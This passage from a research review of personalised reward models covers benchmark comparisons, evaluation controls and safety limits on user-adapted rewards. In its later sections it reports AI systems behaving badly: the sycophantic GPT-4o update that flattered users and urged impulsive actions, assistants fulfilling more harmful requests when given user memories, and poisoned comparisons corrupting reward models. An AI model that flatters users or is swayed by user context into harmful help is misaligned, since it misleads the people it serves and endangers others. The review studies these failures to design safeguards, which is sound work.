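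| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| Comparisons in the input | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| PLUS (written summary) | 51.8 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 58.7 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 / 50.8 | 55.4 / 56.6 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 58.6 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
| SPL | 52.7 / 50.6 | 58.8 / 59.2 | 50.2 / 50.1 |
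| MRM | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| In-Place TTT (next-word objective) | 50.3 / 50.3 | 52.7 / 52.8 | 50.1 / 49.5 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

Only P-TTT and MRM, which adjusts two weights per user, did much better than chance on UF-P-2. That test set has 832 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of pairs alone, and the smaller differences in that column may be sampling noise.

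UF-P-2 is an easier test of adaptation than it looks. If the two types of user disagree on almost every pair, one past answer is enough to identify a user's type, and the model then only has to recognise helpfulness or honesty in new text. MRM's two weights also suit a population of two types. Training covered both types, so the test includes no users of a new type.

PersonalLLM is harder. Telling 120 equally likely users apart takes about 6.9 bits, and four choices between two options provide at most 4 bits, so some of the shortfall would remain with any method. Twenty of the 120 test users were new, but the team reported only a combined accuracy for new and familiar users, so the table doesn't show how well any method adapts to someone new.

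### Why the same methods scored higher elsewhere

VPL's developers reported 75% accuracy with two types of user, compared with 50.2% here. SPL scored five points higher than a shared model in its developers' test with four types, but less than one point higher on UF-P-4.

The small size of the language models doesn't fully explain this. VPL reached its 75% with GPT-2, which is much older than either model here. Posterior collapse is a more likely cause, because VPL scored about the same as the shared model on all three data sets, as it did when Kim and Kim observed the collapse. MRM's developers used text features from a reward model with eight billion parameters, yet its largest gain came with the half-billion and one-billion-parameter models in this comparison.

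The choice of pairs seems to matter more. On PersonalLLM, the shared model scored 86.4% in the tests by Bose's team and 90.5% in the later run by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, but 48.8% here. The later run also trained a small network, so network size can't explain a 40-point gap. Most likely, this version of PersonalLLM consists mainly of pairs that the invented users disagree on. A method that ignored the user's history could score nearly 90% on one version and 50% on the other.

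Bose's team also gave LoRe more history, with nine comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user instead of the four used here. More history would probably help most methods. But MRM and P-TTT beat chance with only four comparisons, so a short history doesn't by itself reduce a method to chance.

The effect of tuning is harder to judge. Wang's team ran the original developers' code and followed their published guidelines, but developers usually know best how to tune their own method. VRF, MRM, PerSPL and P-TTT each came first in the comparison that its own developers ran. GPO's rank varied widely between tests. It did worse than the shared model on UF-P-4, matched it in MRM's test on PRISM, and came first in a third comparison, on explanations of product recommendations.

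### Smaller gains on real choices

The differences between methods nearly disappear on real choices. In tests by Cai and colleagues, an existing reward model with no further training predicted 59.5% of new PRISM users' choices. A shared model that used that model's text features and learned from other participants' comparisons reached 64.2%. Learning from other people therefore added 4.7 points, and MRM added only 0.7 more with the same features.

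GPO matched the shared model at 64.2%, and a fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe reached 64.5%. PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, scored only 61.4%. Most methods were about as accurate on new users as on those they had trained on. Cai's team thinks these results suggest that existing methods learn little about individuals when data are scarce.

MRM beat a shared model by about 20 points on UF-P-2, which has invented users, but by less than one point on PRISM, which has real ones. Wang's team tested P-TTT only on invented users, so it is unknown how much of its 25-point lead over the shared model on UF-P-2 would remain with real people.

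A gain of one point is also hard to confirm. Suppose two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, made up of 5.5% where the better model is right and 4.5% where the other is. A study would need about 7,800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cai's team averaged its results over 20 random divisions of the users, which reduces the effect of luck in any one division but doesn't add new people.

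### Real questions with constructed preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on questions that real people asked about art, lifestyle and society. Each question came with about five criteria for what the person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

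Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a reward model can get some pairs right just by scoring the generally better answer higher. This contradicts the team's conclusion that the two answers in each pair differ only in personal fit.

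The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% on art, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. It received only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person, so these scores measure how well a model can do by knowing what people generally want. In one example, a person with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which many other people would also have found useful. When the same model received the criteria used to produce the answers, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The gain of 23 to 25 points is therefore an upper limit on what knowledge of the person could add.

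The six reward models tested probably rely little on writing style. Their accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points when the team had another language model paraphrase all the answers. Style could still account for some of the accuracy, since a simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time after training on similar pairs.

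Giving reward models information about the person didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Adding ten items from the person's history to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Results were better when a separate model first used the history to predict the person's criteria. Of several models trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the most accurate was a three-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, which scored 69% to 71%. Adding a description of the user lowered its scores by one to three percentage points.

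The benchmark has only one question per person and no past comparisons, so VPL and similar methods used a description of the user instead. Their scores therefore don't measure how well they learn from choices.

### Does a higher score lead to better answers?

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts the quality of a language model's answers. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and separately to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the resulting answers against the personal criteria.

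The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two earlier benchmarks, based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The team calls its benchmark a faithful predictor, but six models are too few to support this, since a random ordering would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The correlations also depend heavily on one reward model, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy, 54% on average, but came second in both tests of answer quality. Leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90.

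The judge also applied the criteria that define the benchmark, which gave the benchmark an advantage over the other two. The people who asked the questions never rated the answers.

Reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models made the answers worse. The language model's average score was 0.136 before training. It fell to 0.077 after training on a reward model with 66% benchmark accuracy, and to 0.093 after training on one with 67%. Over-optimisation is a likely cause, because the training included no penalty for moving away from the original model. Benchmark accuracy is measured on fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how well a reward model will hold up when a language model is trained to maximise its scores.

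### Giving users somebody else's parameters

A personalised method can beat a shared model for reasons unrelated to the user, such as better training. One way to check is to give each user another user's parameters. If accuracy stays the same, the parameters carry little useful information about the individual user.

Ma and colleagues ran this check in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, their study of small ranking models. They used XRec, a data set of explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. A language model wrote candidate explanations from a summary of the user, and each method picked one of 64. The methods included LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and GPO, which learned about each user from up to eight earlier interactions.

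The team scored the chosen text by ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely its wording matches text the user had written. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. "A quiet room by the lake" and "quiet room near the lake" share four words in order and have eleven words in total, so they score 2 × 4 / 11 = 0.73. "Peaceful lodging beside water" means nearly the same but scores 0 against either phrase.

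Swapping parameters or histories between users changed the average score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. On the Amazon data, the team's own ranker improved ROUGE-L by about 0.07 over taking a single candidate, so the effect of the swap was at most about a hundredth of that gain. On this task, the methods evidently learned which explanations were good in general and used almost nothing specific to the user.

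The team's explanation is that the candidates were already personalised, because the language model had the user's summary when it wrote them. This left little for the selection step to personalise. The swap might have had a larger effect if the model had written the candidates without the summary.

The result also depends on how the team defined preferences. For each training pair, the team labelled the explanation with the higher ROUGE-L score as preferred, rather than having a person choose. These labels may reflect chance similarities in wording more than stable tastes, and user parameters can't capture a taste that is missing from the labels.

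ROUGE-L may also miss changes in what the methods selected. After a swap, a method could pick a different explanation that has the same word overlap but that the user likes less. Even BLEU, another measure of word overlap, agreed with ROUGE-L on the best candidate in only 17% to 28% of cases on these data. The swap test is therefore good evidence about selection on XRec, but it doesn't show that these methods ignore the user everywhere. Repeating it on PRISM, where people made the choices, would be more informative.

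### What people thought of adapted robots

Robot studies more often ask people to judge the result, but they are small, and most compare one way of adapting with another.

| Study | People | What the study measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 12 | Ratings of maps of feature values (4 to 28) | The unmodified feature | 22.7 against 12.3 |
| Myers and colleagues | 22 | Deviation of a simulated car from the preferred speed | Asking at random times | 7.9% against 11.3% |
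| Dennler and colleagues | 14 | Ratings of how well two real robots adapted (0 to 8) | Questions chosen by information gain | 5.18 against 4.48 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | Survey ratings after teaching a real arm | Comparisons instead of requests in words | 23.9% higher for requests |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | 24 | Ratings of rules drawn from users' remarks | None | High ratings |

Only the study of calibrated features compared an adapted version with an unadapted one, and its participants rated maps rather than a robot's behaviour. Every condition in the studies by Myers, Dennler and Yang adapted to the person, so although participants may have preferred one way of teaching a robot to another, these studies do not show whether people prefer an adapted robot to one with well-chosen default settings.

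With so few people, a study can detect only large effects. If 14 people each choose between two robots, at least 12 must pick the same one for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

Ratings can also reflect what a robot does during teaching more than what it has learned. Dennler's participants preferred CMA-ES-IG, which shows good and clearly different options, but information gain estimated users' weights more accurately in each of four simulated tasks. The team reports that CMA-ES-IG was never worse by more than 0.03 on average, yet in the voice-selection task its average cosine similarity to the true weights was 0.80, compared with 0.85 for information gain. A better study would let each robot finish learning, then ask people to judge its behaviour without telling them how it had learned.

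Kim and colleagues tested PREC, which is meant for large groups of users, only in simulation.

PReF's test with 28 volunteers, which used text, showed the clearest preference for adapted results. But it did not compare the adapted answers with answers optimised for a shared reward.

### What a convincing study would need

None of these studies used all the controls needed to show that adaptation works for individuals. The most basic control is to test on people who contributed no training data and report their results separately from those of people who did. Testing on new comparisons from people in the training data measures a different ability. If the users are simulated, the new users should follow preference rules that training didn't cover.

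The shared model should have the same text features, training data and tuning effort as the adapted one. Otherwise, a gain from better text features can be mistaken for a gain from personalisation. The adapted model should also make predictions before it has seen any of the person's answers. Suppose it scores 66% with no answers and 67% with ten, while an older shared model scores 60%. The person's answers then account for one point of the seven-point gain.

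The same model should then receive another person's history. If accuracy doesn't fall, the gain didn't come from learning the individual's preferences. Ideally, both people should have answered the same questions, because a history about cooking may be less useful than one about programming for reasons unrelated to taste. The app-screen data suit this test well because everyone judged the same pairs and people often disagreed, so a swapped history would differ in many labels.

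A study should also reverse the labels in each person's history. If the original history raises accuracy from 65% to 68%, the reversed history should lower it below 65%. If accuracy stayed at 68%, the model's predictions would not depend on what the person chose. Asking each person a few questions twice would give an estimate of the highest accuracy possible for that person.

Finally, people must judge the behaviour that each reward produces. Each participant could compare answers or robot movements optimised for their own reward, the shared reward and another participant's reward, without knowing which is which. If people choose the behaviour based on their own reward 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. PReF's volunteers made 420 such choices in total. Choices by the same person are not fully independent, so a real study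 would need more than 780. With robots, each choice may also take several minutes.

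## What should a user's preferences be unable to change?

A method that can fit a reward to anyone's answers can also fit it to bad ones. ICRM, for example, favoured harmful responses when given reversed demonstrations. Someone might choose a path that carries hot coffee over a child's head because they are in a hurry, didn't see the child, or want to cause harm, and the Bradley–Terry loss treats the choice the same way in all three cases.

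### Penalties and limits

Suppose the shared part of the coffee robot's reward deducts 5 from any path that passes over a person. For one user, the personal part is 6 higher for such a path than for a safe detour, because the path is faster. If the two paths are otherwise equal, the dangerous one has a total reward 1 higher than the detour.

A penalty of 10 would fix this case, but user terms have no built-in upper limit. If someone picks the faster path every time, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the weight on speed grows. LoRe and PReF restrict the user weights, but their restrictions don't depend on the size of the harm penalty.

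With a constraint, the planner first discards every path that passes over a person, then ranks the rest by the user's reward. The size of the user's term, whether 6 or 600, makes no difference because the dangerous path is no longer in the ranking. If no path remains, the robot has to stop or ask for help.

*Safe RLHF*, a training method for language models, takes this approach. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, it learns a reward r from comparisons about helpfulness and a separate cost c from comparisons about harm. Training then solves

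maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. (The full objective also keeps the model close to its starting point.) The same paper objects that this gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability.

When rewards are personalised, a limit on average harm doesn't protect every user. Suppose c is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, and its average must not exceed τ = 0.01. Ten of 1,000 equally active users could then receive only harmful answers without breaking the limit, and a personalised system would tend to give those answers to the users whose rewards favour harmful answers. The limit therefore has to hold for each answer, or at least for each user.

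A constraint can also turn back into a penalty. Developers often enforce a constraint by maximising r − λc and raising λ until the average cost is low enough. If they then freeze λ at 5, a user term of 6 again outweighs a cost of 1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes this trade-off during text generation, without changing the language model's weights, so a developer could in principle recompute λ for each user.

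Even a strict limit depends on the model that measures harm. Suppose 10% of a language model's answers to a request are harmful, the user's reward ranks those highest, and the cost model misses 1% of them. With 16 candidates, the user gets a harmful answer 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, over-optimisation raises this to 63%.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began to reverse the update three days later because the model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

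OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum in which the primary signal favours a candid answer by 1 point and the user ratings favour a flattering one by 3. The candid answer leads by 0.2 when the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by the same margin when the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3.

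OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. User approval had become part of the reward and was also part of the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that sought approval too hard. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

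*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still calls the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. These views are compatible if developers use thumbs-down ratings to find failures and leave thumbs-up ratings out of the reward.

This was a change in training that affected all users, so it shows what user feedback can reward but doesn't test adaptation at deployment. OpenAI also reports that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

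### How much do comparisons favour flattery?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked whether people prefer answers that agree with them, using three large sets of human comparisons (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

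Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. Invalid moral or interpersonal claims are a more informative test, and for these the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The behavior that feedback rewards therefore depends heavily on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

A small average gap is only partly reassuring for personal rewards. If half of the users like flattery and half dislike it, a pooled model learns to be neutral, but a model fitted to each person will flatter those who like it. The study measured whole data sets, not individual users, so it can't show how common users who like flattery are.

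A search can then amplify even a slight bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's high-reward answers. For example, if 20% of all answers flatter the user but 40% of the highest-scoring ones do, choosing only from the highest-scoring answers doubles the rate of flattery.

Written criteria can bring in the same bias. Bhattacharjee's team asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, and the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The team trained a separate small model on each rubric and on a rubric for each opposite value. On test prompts, models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The team had picked the 20 values because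 they seemed likely to have this effect. Among 20 random values, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

### Does personalisation weaken safety?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, ran the most direct test on reward models. They took a model already optimised for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% for two sets of simulated users but stayed about level for the Reddit TL;DR raters, who mostly agreed with one another.

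In one of the simulated sets, the users differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted. None of them asked for unsafe answers, so the loss looks like the forgetting that FLoRA tries to prevent. Developers who set aside old comparisons to check for forgetting should therefore include some about safety.

A method that changes only a few user weights can't forget in this way, but it can reduce the weight on a shared function that tracks harm. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that MRM doesn't explicitly enforce safety constraints. They suggest adding constraints that apply to all users during training, or filtering the output with a shared safety model.

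Personal information can also change how a language model interprets a request. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave assistants memories of ordinary conversations about hobbies, work and plans, then sent them harmful requests. In one example, the memory that a user liked hiking made a dangerous question about fire look like one about campfires. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the assistants fulfilled, with the range across five memory systems.

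| Language model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, caused the smallest increase for four of the five models. Adding conversations on one theme, such as money troubles, raised the rate mainly for harmful requests on a related subject. This suggests that the content of the memories matters more than their quantity.

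Bhattacharjee's team found a similar effect on flattery. They gave 14 language models 3,298 prompts written to draw out undue agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the prompt raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile barely changed the rate, so the effect came from the match between profile and prompt. But the team had written each prompt for a particular invented person, and a real user's profile will often have nothing to do with the question.

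*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports exceptions. For example, a memory profile didn't increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building profiles. Any reward model that takes a description of the user as input has the same risk, but the percentages in this paper and the two before it don't apply to reward models, because all three papers tested language models.

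### Comparisons meant to mislead

In a shared training set, a few hostile comparisons can affect every user. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which altering less than 1% of the comparisons corrupted the trained model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses such attacks mathematically to find training methods that resist them.

When a reward model adapts at deployment, misleading feedback affects fewer people but can do damage more easily. If answers change only one user's weights, a hostile account can't affect other users. But a visitor who answers the coffee robot's questions for one afternoon may supply most of the feedback recorded for the host. Methods that allow for mistakes offer little protection, because they assume that wrong answers are occasional.

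One user's answers can also affect other users if developers add answers from deployment to the shared training data, or use one person's answers to predict another's, as the app-screen system does. Developers can check the answers before using them in either way. A robot can also confirm who is answering before it makes a large change.

### Who should set the limits?

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of control over a model's behaviour. The law sets the outer limit and rules out content such as incitement to genocide for everyone. Within the law, each provider decides on behaviour that carries risks for society or divides opinion, so one company might allow a model with far-left or far-right views and another only centrist ones. Users control the rest, such as style and reading level. No tier can override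 the one above it, so the upper two act as constraints rather than penalties that a strong enough user preference could outweigh.

One argument for giving users more control is that a shared default isn't neutral. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers have typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, who followed guidelines from a handful of researchers. They cite a system that put Western customs first when asked what a wedding looks like. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the withdrawn update, concedes that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

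One reply is that people don't always choose what they would want on reflection, and Kirk and colleagues don't claim that a personalised model serves its user's best interests. *Position* (2026) describes reports of people who told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation, and they came to treat its supportive words as part of their evidence. According to the paper, the chatbot failed to separate reassurance from endorsement. A reasonable boundary based on that distinction would let users decide how gently a model corrects them, but not whether it treats a false claim as true. This boundary is harder to apply to moral questions, where people disagree about what the correction should be.

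The case for shared limits is strongest when someone other than the user could be harmed. The host can accept a risk to their own laptop, but not to the guest's, and certainly not to a child. Kirk and colleagues connect this to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which personalisation is acceptable if it doesn't harm others. They add that harms can build up across users. If a million people each get a model that confirms their politics, society may become more polarised, even if none of them does any damage individually.

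Critics of shared limits can object that the middle tier gives companies a lot of power, and Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives that shape it. A company that earns more when people keep chatting has little reason to set a strict limit on flattery. This is a good argument for having outsiders scrutinize providers' limits, but it doesn't show that each user should be able to remove them.

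Uniform limits can also be too loose for some users. *SafeCRS* (2026), on systems that recommend products in conversation, notes that a horror film or non-halal food may be fine for one person and wrong for another, depending on age, culture or past trauma. Users could therefore be allowed to tighten a limit but not loosen it. If the shared rule keeps the robot 30 cm from a hot stove, the host could ask for 60 cm but not 10 cm. A stricter limit should apply only to the person who chose it. Otherwise, one member of a household could decide what another may read.

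### Safeguards

For mild conflicts, such as between brevity and completeness, a cap on the user term may be enough:

reward = shared reward + C × tanh(user term / C)

The cap keeps the user term between −C and C and barely changes small values. To preserve a penalty of 5 on a harmful option, C must be below 2.5, because the user term can raise the harmful option's score and lower the safe one's at the same time. With C = 3, it can shift the difference between the two scores by almost 6. With C = 2, the shift is less than 4, so the safe option stays ahead if the two are otherwise equal. Only a test with real users could show how much useful adaptation the cap would prevent.

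Serious harms need a separately trained limit that no personal data can relax. One design checks each answer with and without the user's profile and requires it to pass both times. The profile can then make the system stricter, as *SafeCRS* recommends, but not more lenient. As a result, the system may refuse a nurse's question about lethal doses even when the nurse's job would justify it. To reduce flattery, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction, though the system then has to recognise such questions.

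Users should also be able to inspect and reset what the system has learned about them. This is easy when the system stores a few named weights, or plain rules like those in the navigation system by Sethuraman and colleagues. Nobody can read a latent vector, but the system could show users pairs of options whose order the vector has reversed. A full reset has to delete everything derived from the user's answers, including summaries and pseudo-labels. Any policy already trained on the personal reward needs a reset too.

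Finally, the system can return to the shared reward when it knows little about the user:

reward = (1 − a) × shared reward + a × personal reward

The weight on the personal reward, a, could be the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the user's preferences that their answers have removed. Methods such as VRF can estimate this uncertainty. If 80% of it remains after a few answers, the personal reward counts for 20%. This limits the effect of slips and of a visitor's first few answers, although the shared reward still favours the majority. It doesn't stop a consistently hostile user, because fifty answers in favour of dangerous paths leave little uncertainty and give the personal reward almost full weight. The robot is then safe only if it discards those paths before ranking the rest.
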